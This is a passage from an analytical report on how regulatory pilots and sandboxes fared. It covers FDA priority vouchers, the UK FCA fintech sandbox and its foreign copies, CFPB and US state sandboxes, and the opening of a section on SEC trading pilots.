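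The rare pediatric disease voucher programme lapsed for more than 13 months, even though it had wide support. The House of Representatives passed a renewal without opposition in December 2025, but the bill stalled in the Senate. President Trump signed the renewal on 3 February 2026 as part of a spending law, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026) reports that the FDA soon awarded a voucher for a drug it had approved during the lapse.

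For much of this time, FDA officials were hesitant at best about the programme, and by 2024 they had only recently come to support it, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Temporary Extension for the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher* (2024). Drug companies lobbied to keep the programme, which had produced 63 vouchers across 47 diseases. Their lobbying fits Wallsten's argument that the users of a scheme organise to defend it before anyone knows whether it works. The 2026 law, passed 14 years after Congress created the vouchers, also orders GAO to study how effective they are, according to Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*.

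The programme is in use and has survived several changes of president, but it is not a durable regime because it has an end date. It is best treated as an unfinished case, although in mid-2025 it could have appeared to be withdrawn.

### The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a pilot with a similar name but a different purpose, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. Each voucher applies to one particular application, which the FDA aimed to decide on in one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. The company cannot sell the voucher or use it for another drug. To qualify, a product had to serve at least one of five national priorities, which included lowering prices and moving production to the United States. Reviewers would present each application to a council that included senior officials, but the relevant FDA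 centre would still make the final decision.

The FDA explained the pilot's legal basis in a public hearing notice, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), citing its "general authority" to carry out the two main statutes on drugs and biological products. Congress had passed no law to create the pilot, and critics objected to this from the start. Inside Health Policy's *Makary's New Voucher Program Lacks Legal Authority, Expert Alleges* reported a former FDA lawyer's doubts in July 2025. Later, PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* described uncertainty among senior FDA officials about who could legally sign the approvals. The consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that Congress had created the FDA's other priority review programmes through specific provisions of law.

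Schiller (2026) told the FDA's public hearing that the agency has substantial inherent authority to decide how to use its resources. This seems right about speed, since reviewing one drug sooner than another does not obviously need a new law. Choosing drugs for their price or factory location is harder to defend. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026), the former FDA official Grail Sipes warned that some of the priorities might lie outside the agency's remit, and that a company whose competitor received a voucher could sue. Schiller also wanted clear criteria for choosing drugs, set out in a regulation or guidance.

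The pilot grew quickly. The FDA had planned to choose up to five companies in the first year (Eglovitch, 2025, *Questions remain as FDA opens submissions for new priority voucher program*), but it gave vouchers to nine on 16 October 2025, the first day of awards. In all, 22 drugs received vouchers, and the FDA has approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have, according to a Reuters investigation cited in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026).

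Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November Reuters, citing internal documents and six people close to the matter, reported that the agency had shelved the pilot, according to pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026). Companies can still apply, but their applications are not advancing. The council is inactive, and career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, disputes that the pilot is over and says the agency is using feedback from the hearing to refine it.

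New voucher awards are a better measure than approvals of whether the pilot is still in use, because companies that already hold vouchers can keep receiving approvals for months after the special procedure has stopped. The FDA's web page for the pilot, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, lists approvals on 1 and 17 July, and McGovern counts five in total since May, so Pharmaphorum was mistaken in reporting that the agency had cleared no drugs under the scheme since Makary's departure. However, Reuters found that the council had not vetted the two most recent drugs.

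By that measure the pilot has stalled. It could still recover, but nobody is in a strong position to revive it. The White House withdrew its nominee for FDA commissioner in November (Gardner 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). Congress must renew the law under which drug companies pay the FDA for reviews, and Sipes expected it to do so by 30 September 2027. The renewal could give the pilot a statutory basis, but summaries of the negotiations between the FDA and industry showed little interest in it when Sipes wrote in March 2026.

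### Whether legal authority explains the difference

| Mechanism | Legal basis at the start | What happened later | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | FDA regulation | Congress wrote it into statute | Durable |
| Software precertification | Existing device law | The FDA said it needed a new law | Withdrawn |
| Rare paediatric disease voucher | Statute with an end date | Eight extensions and one partial lapse | Unfinished |
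| Commissioner's National Priority Voucher | The FDA's general authority | No new vouchers after May 2026 | Stalled |

Of the four schemes, only the two that now have a specific statute are in use; the others never had one. This only partly supports the legal explanation, because accelerated approval began without its own statute and had been running for five years before Congress recognised anything like it. Congress probably wrote it into law partly because it had already lasted. Classifying the four schemes only by their current legal basis would therefore credit the statute with survival that came before it.

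Accelerated approval was established by a formal regulation in 1992. To make a regulation, the FDA has to publish a proposal, consider comments and issue a final text, and it generally has to follow the same steps to repeal one. The Commissioner's voucher relied on a web page, an internal manual and Commissioner Makary's enthusiasm. After Makary left, officials could end the pilot by not awarding any more vouchers. They may well have had the power to continue it, but nothing required them to.

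An end date can cause a programme to lapse even when the agency's authority is clear. Congress had clearly authorised the FDA to award paediatric vouchers, but the programme partly lapsed because the law required Congress to renew it by a deadline. Without an end date, it would have continued through the confusion of December 2024 with no further action.

The legal explanation is strongest for Pre-Cert, where the FDA lacked the power to do what it was testing. Reviewing an application faster is mostly a matter of how an agency uses its staff, but exempting a trusted company's product from a legally required review would take a change in the law. The FDA also had too few companies in the pilot and could not say which devices would be safe to exempt. Even if Congress had changed the law in 2018, the agency might still have decided not to go ahead.

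The design of the two vouchers suggests another explanation. A paediatric voucher can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and any company working on a rare childhood disease can hope to earn one, so many companies have a reason to lobby for the programme. A Commissioner's voucher helps only one application. Companies that have already used theirs gain little from keeping the pilot open, and those still hoping for one cannot know whether the FDA would choose them. Industry groups asked how the pilot would become a full programme, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*, but that was far less than the sustained campaign that brought back the paediatric voucher.

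## The British financial sandbox and its copies abroad

The FDA's precertification pilot failed partly because the agency lacked the legal power to do what it was testing. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, could already license a firm on restricted terms and waive some of its own rules, so it did not need a new law to open its sandbox in 2016. The sandbox is still running, and regulators in dozens of countries have copied it. It is much less clear how often a sandbox test leads to a new rule.

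### From application to exit

A start-up called Laka wanted to sell bicycle insurance without a fixed premium. Customers would pay at the end of each month, based on the cost of that month's claims, up to a cap. Laka didn't know how the law would classify such a business. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of its services for innovative firms, reports that FCA staff told Laka informally which regulated activities its model involved, so that it could apply for a restricted licence. They also helped it plan a test with safeguards for customers. Laka now sells its insurance without those restrictions.

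A firm can apply at any time of year. According to the FCA, the firm must show that its product is new, would benefit consumers and is ready to test, and that it needs the regulator's help. The FCA aims to screen each application within three weeks, and a panel of senior staff then takes 8 to 12 weeks to decide. An accepted firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare. If its product involves a regulated activity, it must also apply for an authorisation that covers only the agreed test. The test usually lasts about six months. The firm then has three months to submit a final report, and if the test went well, it can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions.

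For some tests the FCA waives or modifies one of its own rules, though it cannot waive national or international law. If the FCA can offer neither a waiver nor formal guidance, it can promise in writing not to take disciplinary action over the test. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page says that this promise ends with the test and does not limit what the firm may owe its customers. Much of the help is advice, and the FCA reserves the right to change its informal advice.

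All of this applies to one firm at a time, and the process never requires the FCA to reconsider the rule that obstructed the firm.

### From fixed rounds to a permanent service

Until August 2021, firms could apply only during set windows, and the FCA admitted them in seven groups, called cohorts. It then began taking applications all year. A review of British financial technology, or fintech, had recommended the change, as King reported in *FCA opens up regulatory sandbox*.

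The sandbox is a durable regime by the standard used for the other mechanisms. It has no end date, firms use it, and it has survived a new chief executive at the FCA in 2020 and a change of governing party in 2024. However, it has few users. The figures below come from the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request (FCA, 2026).

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
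| Seven cohorts, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the cohorts, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| January to December 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

These rows add up to 823 applications, of which the FCA accepted 202, or about one in four. They leave out the first three months of 2024, for which the FCA gave no separate figure. The FCA accepted a few firms more than once.

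The collapse in 2022 and 2023 is probably exaggerated. Financial Planning Today's *600 firms use FCA's regulatory sandbox* named 20 firms accepted from 94 applications since August 2021, while the FCA's table has only six acceptances by the end of 2023. Some firms may be missing from the table's 2022 and 2023 rows because the FCA calculated some figures by subtracting one published total from another, and its public list adds a firm only when testing begins.

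The FCA accepted about 33 firms a year when it admitted them in cohorts, and about 15 a year under the permanent service in the two years to March 2026. In the second of those years, applications nearly tripled but acceptances fell slightly. The FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of statistics on its innovation services, attributes the lower acceptance rate to the higher volume and to firms using other kinds of support. The most common reasons for refusal were that the firm did not need the help or that its idea was not new enough. That is reasonable for a scheme meant for new ideas, but it means that a product can stop qualifying for the sandbox even though the rules for it have not changed.

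Many of the firms accepted into the sandbox never run a test. Retail lenders made about 98 applications by the end of 2023. The FCA accepted 35 of them, and 36% of those, or about 13, tested their product. Across the four sectors for which the FCA published a figure, the share of accepted firms that tested ranged from 25% for investment funds using digital tokens to 67% for services aimed at people whom banks serve badly. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox* reports a higher share for the first year, when 41 of the 50 accepted firms had tested or were testing. Research reported by FF News found that firms had trouble finding customers willing to take part, which may explain some of the dropouts.

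The available counts of surviving firms are about five years old. Around 2020, 80% of the firms admitted to the sandbox were still operating, compared with 57% of those the FCA had turned down, according to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*. eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed* reports an almost identical result from 2021, when the news site AltFi found that 22% of participants had gone out of business. Nine of the 24 firms in the second cohort had already closed. The share of those early participants still in business today must be the same or lower, because most were only a few years old at the time.

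### What admission does for a firm

The FCA chooses firms that have a working product and a credible plan. Such firms would probably fail less often even without the sandbox, so the gap between 80% and 57% does not show that the sandbox helps firms survive.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, tried to separate the effect of the sandbox from the effect of selection. They collected data on the money British fintechs raised between 2014 and 2019, for firms that entered the sandbox and a large group of similar firms that did not. Because firms entered in batches, the researchers could compare funding before and after each batch entered, between firms already inside and firms still outside at the same date. A general boom in fintech investment would have raised funding for both groups, so it could not explain a difference between them.

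After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any capital. They were also significantly more likely to survive and obtain patents.

The working paper *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020) suggests that the sandbox helped because it made firms easier for investors to judge and reduced the cost of dealing with regulation. Several of its findings fit this explanation. The effect was larger for small and young firms, about which investors know least. More of the money came from first-time investors and from abroad. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer less.

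But investors may also have treated admission as an endorsement by the FCA. The law professor Hilary Allen points out in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that the study does not rule this out. If investors mainly respond to that endorsement, part of the gain may come at the expense of rivals the FCA rejected. Using batches also cannot fully solve the selection problem, since the FCA might be good at spotting firms that are about to grow.

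*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence that the benefits spread to British fintechs outside the sandbox. This makes it less likely that the sandbox only moves money between firms.

Both studies measure what happened to companies, and neither shows whether the FCA changed a rule or customers were better off. Cornelli and colleagues caution that helping young firms raise money is only one of several aims, including consumer protection and financial stability.

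### From a test to a rule

Some sandbox tests in Britain did feed into rules. One involved variable recurring payments, which let customers approve a series of payments from their bank account once instead of every time. The body that sets standards for sharing bank data tested the idea in the sandbox, partly to find out whether consumers understood it, and used the results to write consumer protection guidelines. The Competition and Markets Authority, a separate regulator that already had power over Britain's nine biggest banking groups, then ordered those groups to make the changes needed for such payments. It is hard to say whether the order would have been different without the evidence from the sandbox.

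In February 2026 the FCA began using the sandbox more like a pilot. It chose four firms from 20 applicants to test stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, while still preparing the rules for them. Financial IT's *FCA Selects 4 Firms To Test Stablecoin Innovation In Its Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) reports that the tests were meant to help the FCA assess its proposed policy in live use. The FCA is thus returning to cohorts, but now forms them around a policy question. Its *Innovation Insights* says it wants more such groups, because firms that test similar products at the same time produce evidence it can compare.

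Other regulators copied the sandbox long before there was much evidence of any kind. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, 70% of them in emerging and developing economies. More than half dated from 2018 and 2019, according to the World Bank's *Key Data from Regulatory Sandboxes across the Globe* (2020). In July 2026 the Datasphere Initiative (2026), an organisation that maps sandboxes, counted 263 in 93 countries, but that total covers every sector, so it does not show how much the number of financial sandboxes has grown.

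Such totals also include sandboxes that have not opened. The Datasphere Initiative's *Exploring the Sandbox Landscape in Asia* found 54 in October 2025, of which 33 were operating and 19 had only been announced.

In 2019 the World Bank and CGAP, a research group that works on access to finance for poor people, asked financial regulators what their sandboxes had achieved. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* reports that half of the first 28 to reply said they had changed rules in connection with sandbox tests "and similar initiatives". But when the same researchers then looked at public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes, they saw little evidence of formal rule changes.

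Several things could explain the difference. The regulators were judging their own schemes, and those proud of their sandboxes may have been more likely to reply. The question also covered more than sandboxes, a qualification the World Bank's report omits a year later when it says that live testing led to changed regulations at about half of the authorities. On the other hand, CGAP acknowledged that regulators might have changed how they interpret a rule without rewriting it, or that formal changes might take longer to appear. Most of the sandboxes were only a year or two old.

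Sandboxes can lead to general rules for a whole market, as examples from the World Bank show. A sandbox in Thailand helped the central bank and industry agree common standards for payments by QR code. Malaysia's central bank used its sandbox to develop a policy on checking customers' identities online. In Kenya, a test by a company that arranged online loans to small businesses contributed to guidelines on crowdfunding. The World Bank chose these as notable examples, so they don't show how often sandboxes lead to general rules.

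Probably no more than half of the early financial sandboxes had led to any rule change by 2019, and the share that had led to a formal, published change was probably much lower.

### Small numbers in Australia, New Zealand and across borders

Australia tried a sandbox with hardly any selection. From December 2016 its financial markets regulator, ASIC, let eligible firms test certain services for up to 12 months without a licence if they notified it first. In September 2020 the government replaced this exemption with a broader one that lasts up to 24 months. By late 2021 seven firms had used the first scheme and eight had used the second. Use had risen from about two firms a year to about six, which suggests the broader terms helped, though six a year is still very few for a national scheme. The second scheme's total has probably grown in the five years since.

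New Zealand's Financial Markets Authority launched a pilot sandbox in December 2024. It drew interest from 24 firms and admitted six. Chmiel (2026) reports in *Frustration With Uncertainty, Cost* that by May 2026 the regulator could identify only one that had reached the market. That firm issued a stablecoin tied to the New Zealand dollar. In March 2026 the regulator ruled that the coin was not a financial product, and within about ten days the firm's Australian parent was reportedly trying to sell the business.

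The regulator's chief executive, Samantha Barass, said participants were frustrated by "uncertainty, cost, and the steep transition to full licensing". The regulator is developing an "on-ramp" licence, which would give innovative firms a gentler route into the market. If the licence goes ahead, the pilot will have led to a permanent change despite producing almost no products. The case is still unfinished, and the pilot had run for only 17 months, so the other five firms may still launch.

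The attempt to run one sandbox across several countries did worse. In October 2020 the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators that the FCA helped found, invited applications from firms that wanted to test in more than one country. Each firm had to meet the entry conditions of every country it chose. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. Allen notes that 23 regulators took part and that there had been no second round by 2025. The network still exists and has more than 90 members.

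Weak demand explains part of this. In the 2019 survey, sandboxes had accepted an average of 13 applications each, compared with 170 for innovation hubs, which answer firms' questions about the rules but do not run tests. The World Bank found that some countries had opened a sandbox despite having almost no fintech industry to use it. Few companies applied, fewer were accepted, and the World Bank thought the costs to the regulator might have exceeded the benefits.

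Canadian regulators found it hard to end the special treatment. Provincial securities regulators had relaxed some rules for cryptocurrency trading platforms on the understanding that the firms would later comply in full. According to research by the law professor Douglas Sarro, which Allen describes, the platforms still could not meet the ordinary rules when the relief was due to end. Rather than shut down businesses that by then had staff and customers, the regulators let them keep their exemptions. Wallsten observed something similar in the American radio spectrum case, although the Canadian exemptions applied only to firms that had been in the sandbox.

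### Allen's critique and the case for learning

Allen concludes that after ten years there is hardly any solid evidence that sandboxes have made the public better off.

First, the lessons from a sandbox may not hold for the rest of the market. Only volunteers enter, so the regulator does not see firms that designed their products to comply with existing law or firms that insist the law does not apply to them. The regulator then chooses among the volunteers, often without clear criteria.

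She also thinks a sandbox changes the regulator's attitude, because officials who have picked a firm and coached it through a test will want it to succeed. They get much of their information about the technology from the firm, and may come to share its view of which rules are unnecessary. The worry is plausible, and the Canadian exemptions fit it, but one country's treatment of cryptocurrency is a narrow basis for a claim about sandboxes everywhere.

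Allen's last argument is about the resources that sandboxes require. She cites a 2019 report for the United Nations in which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated what their sandbox would need. The report also concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test.

Defenders reply that changed rules are the wrong measure. In the World Bank survey, about 73% of regulators said that running a sandbox had improved their understanding of fintech, and about 85% said it had helped them assess whether their laws were suitable. A regulator learns something useful when a test shows that an existing rule works well, even though the rule stays the same. Firms also benefit from finding out early which licence they need. Singapore's financial regulator gave guidance to about 140 firms in connection with its sandbox,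 but 75% of applicants later withdrew or went ahead without entering it, so a count of tests or new rules would leave them out.

The reply is convincing about guidance but less so about sandboxes. If most firms in Singapore only needed a question answered, an advice office would have served them at lower cost, as the World Bank also says. In Britain, too, the FCA had by the end of 2023 supported 735 applicants through Innovation Pathways, which offers advice without a live test, but only 172 through the sandbox. The survey answers on learning are also self-assessments, like the answers on changed rules that CGAP could not confirm from public records.

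Live tests are better justified when a regulator has a particular rule in mind and needs to see how real customers behave under it. The recurring payments test partly served this purpose, and the stablecoin tests are intended to. Most of the FCA's other tests began with a product that a firm wanted to sell.

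## Consumer finance sandboxes in the United States

Unlike the British sandbox, its main American counterpart has not survived changes of leadership. Between September 2019 and May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees household financial products such as loans and payment services, opened a sandbox, closed it, opened a stricter one and closed that too. Several states also copied the British model, but most of their sandboxes attracted no firms.

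### Four decisions in under six years

The CFPB began with no-action letters, in which it tells a firm it will not take enforcement action over a particular product. It adopted its first policy on these letters in February 2016 and intended to issue only a few a year. In the first three years it issued one, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025).

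Kathleen Kraninger, who became CFPB director under President Trump, wanted to help more firms. In September 2019 the agency simplified its no-action letters and added a Compliance Assistance Sandbox, which offered stronger protection. The agency would state that a product complied with a federal law on lending terms, electronic payments or credit discrimination. A firm that followed the agreed conditions in good faith would not be liable under that law during the test.

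| Date | Director | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2019 | Kathleen Kraninger | Opened the sandbox and widened the letters | Legal uncertainty can hold back products that help consumers |
| 30 September 2022 | Rohit Chopra | Ended both | They had not produced innovation that helped consumers, and were not open enough to the public |
| 10 January 2025 | Rohit Chopra | Issued stricter versions of both | New conditions would prevent favouritism and false claims of endorsement |
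| 12 May 2025 | Russell Vought (acting) | Withdrew both | Guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces burdens on firms |

The 2022 closure was largely procedural. US agencies need clearance to collect information from the public, and the clearance for the two application forms was due to expire on 30 September. The CFPB's *Statement on Competition and Innovation* (2022) announced that the agency would not renew the clearance and rescinded both policies from that date. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB scraps No Action Letter and Compliance Assistance Sandbox programs* (2022), the CFPB had already called the schemes "ineffective" in May and complained that some firms claimed benefits it had never given them.

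Chopra issued the new versions ten days before President Trump returned to office. Under the CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025), an applicant had to show that its product addressed an unmet consumer need. Firms that had faced enforcement action over consumer finance law in the previous five years could not apply, and approved firms could not advertise their approval. The CFPB would publish each application for 60 days of comment, invite the applicant's competitors to apply, and never approve only one firm on a topic. The policy lasted four months. The law firm Husch Blackwell had advised clients not to apply and predicted that the policy would not survive the new administration.

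Vought withdrew the sandbox policy along with the new no-action letter policy and 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives the same reasons for all 67. Vought wanted less guidance, was cutting back enforcement, and argued that firms had no strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. Dropping a sandbox is consistent with favouring lighter regulation, because a promise not to enforce a law is worth less when the agency is enforcing less anyway. The version Vought inherited also had little appeal to industry.

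The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but it does not appear to have issued a replacement. In June 2026, with Vought still in charge, it also rescinded a 2020 opinion on special credit programmes, according to CU Times' *CFPB Rescinds Guidance on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026). The policy could change again under a permanent director. President Trump's nominee had a confirmation hearing in July, according to Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*.

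### Why each director could start again

These sandbox and no-action letter policies were all policy statements, which explain how an agency intends to use powers it already has. An agency can issue or withdraw a policy statement immediately, without the proposal and comment steps that made the FDA's accelerated approval regulation hard to repeal. A statute is even harder to repeal, because only Congress can do it.

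Kraninger asked for public comments before issuing the 2019 policies, but voluntary consultation does not turn a policy statement into a regulation. Chopra therefore rescinded the policies without asking for comments.

A determined director can also change a regulation. In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, its rule on credit discrimination. But it would have been very difficult to change a rule as quickly as Vought withdrew 67 guidance documents, one month after ordering a review of them.

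In 2022 Chopra kept Kraninger's third policy of 2019, which let firms test new ways of presenting information to customers, and it is not among the 67 documents that Vought withdrew. It may have helped that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the CFPB, specifically authorises such trials. However, sandbox approvals also relied on provisions in three statutes, so the legal basis may not be the full explanation. A trial of clearer wording is also less likely to provoke opposition than a shield from liability.

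The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) suggests that Congress could make sandboxes more stable by writing them into law. One bill in the Congress that ended in January 2025 would have restored the 2019 policies, but it did not pass.

### What happened to Upstart and PayActiv

The CFPB granted ten letters and similar orders through the office that ran the 2019 policies. That is few for a national scheme, although one letter covered more than 1,600 housing advice agencies. Two of the ten ended in June 2022, a few weeks after the CFPB said it would scrap the schemes.

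Upstart runs a lending platform that uses an AI model to decide which applicants its partner banks should lend to and at what price. The CFPB gave Upstart no-action letters in 2017 and November 2020 that protected it from action under the credit discrimination law. The second letter was to last 36 months, and Upstart had to tell the agency before making significant changes to the model.

On 13 April 2022 Upstart said it wanted to add many new variables, and the CFPB asked for more time to review them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), Upstart wanted to respond quickly to market changes, so it asked to shorten the term of its no-action letter to 18 months, which would have run out by 30 May. The CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter, and did so on 8 June.

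PayActiv lets employees draw wages they have already earned before payday, then recovers the money from their next pay packet. In December 2020 the CFPB gave it a sandbox approval, reasoning that the service was not credit because PayActiv neither assessed credit risk nor required a fee. On 3 June 2022 the CFPB warned PayActiv that it might end the approval because the company had wrongly implied that the agency endorsed its products. PayActiv said on 21 June that it planned to change its fees, which would have required a modified approval. It asked to end the approval instead, and the CFPB agreed on 30 June.

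Neither order shut down a business. Both companies gave up their protection to be able to change a product without waiting for the agency. The change of policy was therefore not the only cause, and Upstart had announced its new variables a month before the CFPB said it would close the schemes. PayActiv's choice seems less voluntary, since it had already received a warning. Both cases also show a weakness in approving a fixed version of a product. This may work for a savings account, but an AI lending model can change every few months.

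The companies kept some of what they had gained. Upstart listed on the stock market within weeks of receiving its second no-action letter. The CFPB later complained that outsiders had read the letters as confirmation that Upstart's lending model was lawful. Meanwhile, an independent monitor had found that the model rejected Black applicants disproportionately often.

PayActiv and its competitors faced a longer period of uncertainty. The CFPB later proposed an interpretation that arguably contradicted PayActiv's approval. In January 2025 it rescinded a separate 2020 opinion on early wage payments, and four months later Vought withdrew both the opinion and its rescission. PayActiv's approval had not settled whether such products counted as credit. In December 2025 the CFPB issued a new advisory opinion that early wage payments meeting certain conditions are not credit under Regulation Z, its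 rule on lending terms.

### Five of eighteen

Eric Peterson of the Pelican Institute, a think tank in Louisiana, counted 18 American sandboxes in March 2022 and found that only 5 had ever had a participant (*Regulatory Sandboxes: Where Innovation Happens*, 2022). They were the CFPB's sandbox, the financial sandboxes of Arizona, Hawaii and West Virginia, and Utah's sandbox for legal services. Without the CFPB's sandbox, the share was 4 of 17 (24%). Peterson supports sandboxes, so he had no obvious reason to understate their use. But many of the 18 had opened shortly before or during the pandemic, which left them little time to attract firms.

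Nobody appears to have repeated the full count. The Congressional Research Service found financial sandboxes in at least ten states in January 2025 but did not say how many had users. The best partial update is the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's (2023) yearly review of the state's own sandbox, which also covers other states. By early 2023, Utah had merged several industry-specific sandboxes into a general one with two participants, its legal sandbox had grown to 48 participants, and Ohio had passed a law to create a new financial sandbox. The department still concluded that few states with sandboxes had seen meaningful participation.

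Arizona opened the first state sandbox in August 2018, under its attorney general. A firm can test a product on a limited number of customers for two years without a state licence, and some firms can get an extension of up to a year. The firm must then obtain a licence or stop. *Fintech Regulatory Sandboxes* (Caridas, 2019) reports that the scheme had three participants by February 2019. More joined that year, but Peterson found only one new participant between the end of 2019 and early 2022. Peterson counted 38 participants in financial sandboxes nationwide, of which about 25 were in Hawaii or at the CFPB, leaving roughly 13 for Arizona and West Virginia together.

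Arizona has since opened its sandbox to innovations outside finance, and the program was still in the Arizona Revised Statutes in 2026. The original law set it to end on 1 July 2028, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives.

**Nevada** passed its sandbox law in June 2019. The law allowed up to 26 approvals between January 2020 and December 2022, and the state appears to have granted none. In 2022 it received one application, from a company that wanted to provide payment terminals for foreign tourists. The state rejected the application because it was incomplete and the planned test would have broken the scheme's limits on money transfers.

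The sandbox has no end date, but the director's power to approve applications expired on 31 December 2022. The department called this an "effective suspension" and asked the legislature to restore the power if it wanted the sandbox to continue.

**Hawaii** opened a sandbox because its own rules made it nearly impossible for digital currency companies to do business there. Since 2017, the state had required these companies to hold cash equal to the value of their customers' coins, so a firm whose customers owned $1 million of bitcoin needed another $1 million in cash. In March 2020, the state launched a trial in which it gave selected companies no-action letters. Eleven companies started that August, and four more joined in June 2021.

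The trial was due to wind down by December 2022. When Peterson wrote, the state had neither extended it nor changed the requirement that had made it necessary. The state could still have changed the requirement, renewed the letters or let them lapse, so the eventual outcome is unclear.

| Scheme | Participants | Latest position in these accounts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB sandbox and no-action letters | 10 letters and orders from the office that ran the 2019 policies | Closed in 2022, reopened and closed again in 2025 | Withdrawn |
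| Arizona | One new firm from the end of 2019 to early 2022 | In law, due to end in July 2028 | Stalled |
| Nevada | None by the end of 2022 | No power to approve firms after 2022 | Stalled |
| Hawaii | 15 | Due to close in December 2022 | Undecided in March 2022 |
| West Virginia | At least one by March 2022 | Open in March 2022 | Unfinished |
| Utah's merged industry sandboxes | None by March 2022 | Part of a general sandbox | Absorbed |
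| Utah legal services | 48 by early 2023 | Extended from 2022 to 2027 | Unfinished |

Arizona's classification is the least certain because its recent numbers may be better. Even if they are, the scheme has an end date, so it is not yet a durable regime. The 13 sandboxes that had no participants in March 2022 were all stalled then, though some were too new for this to mean much.

### Why so few firms applied

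Market size is the simplest explanation, but it does not account for every state's results. Vermont has fewer than 700,000 residents, and an insurer may not find enough customers there to make a test worthwhile. Participants told Peterson that they wanted states to recognise each other's approvals, so that one application would give them access to several markets. However, Hawaii attracted 15 firms, while Nevada, with more than twice the population, attracted none.

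Federal law limits what a state can offer. Arizona can excuse a lender from its own licensing rules but not from the federal rules on disclosing the cost of a loan. Urbina's *Arizona Fintech Sandbox Begins Accepting Applications* noted this limit when the scheme opened. A firm worried mainly about federal law would gain little. This limit cannot be the main explanation either, because the CFPB could grant relief from some federal laws and still approved only ten requests. The CFPB's approvals also could not stop a state from suing.

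The option of applying for an ordinary licence explains more of the sandboxes' low use. A firm that enters Arizona's sandbox must still apply for a licence within about two years, and until then it must accept a customer cap and extra reporting. Many firms would sensibly apply for the licence at once, or start in a state where it is easier to get. Nevada's officials listed this among the causes of low use, along with firms that did not want any regulator and products that did not fit the scheme. They sent the three firms that enquired in 2022 to the state's licensing staff, and none had applied to the sandbox by the end of the year.

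The two busiest state schemes fit this explanation. In Hawaii, the cash requirement made the ordinary route almost unusable. In Utah, the usual rules allowed only lawyers to own a law firm, so a company with other owners had no ordinary licence to apply for. The state's supreme court could relax those rules without a federal agency's agreement.

Peterson puts more weight on design and publicity. He argues that firms prefer a sandbox with broad exemptions to one that makes them identify each rule they want waived, and he credits Hawaii's officials with contacting companies directly. Publicity probably helped, but broad exemptions were not enough in Nevada, and Utah's legal sandbox filled up even though it waived only specific rules.

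## Pilots in US stock and options trading

Most American sandboxes depended on firms choosing to enter, and few did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US stock and options markets, can instead change a trading rule for selected stocks and require everyone who trades them to follow it. It can then compare those stocks with others still under the old rule.

Of the five SEC pilots covered here, three became permanent rules, one expired without leading to a rule, and a court struck down the fifth before it began. These are selected, well-documented cases, so three in five is not a base rate. No scholar or official body appears to have published a complete count.

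A complete count would have to include obscure pilots. The brokerage firm Themis Trading describes one that started in January 2013 on Cboe's BYX exchange and was meant to get small investors slightly better prices. The SEC allowed five extensions before it opened proceedings on whether the pilot could become permanent. Other cases are unfinished. Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading* describes an exemption that took effect in September 2026 and allows certain crypto projects, for five years, to support trading in digital tokens that represent shares without registering as exchanges or dealers.

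### Lifting the limits on short selling

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. From 1937 the New York Stock Exchange allowed a short sale only at a price above the last different price. If a share had just fallen from $20.10 to $20.00, a short seller had to find a buyer willing to pay more than $20.00, so they could not push the price down further. Nasdaq had a similar restriction.

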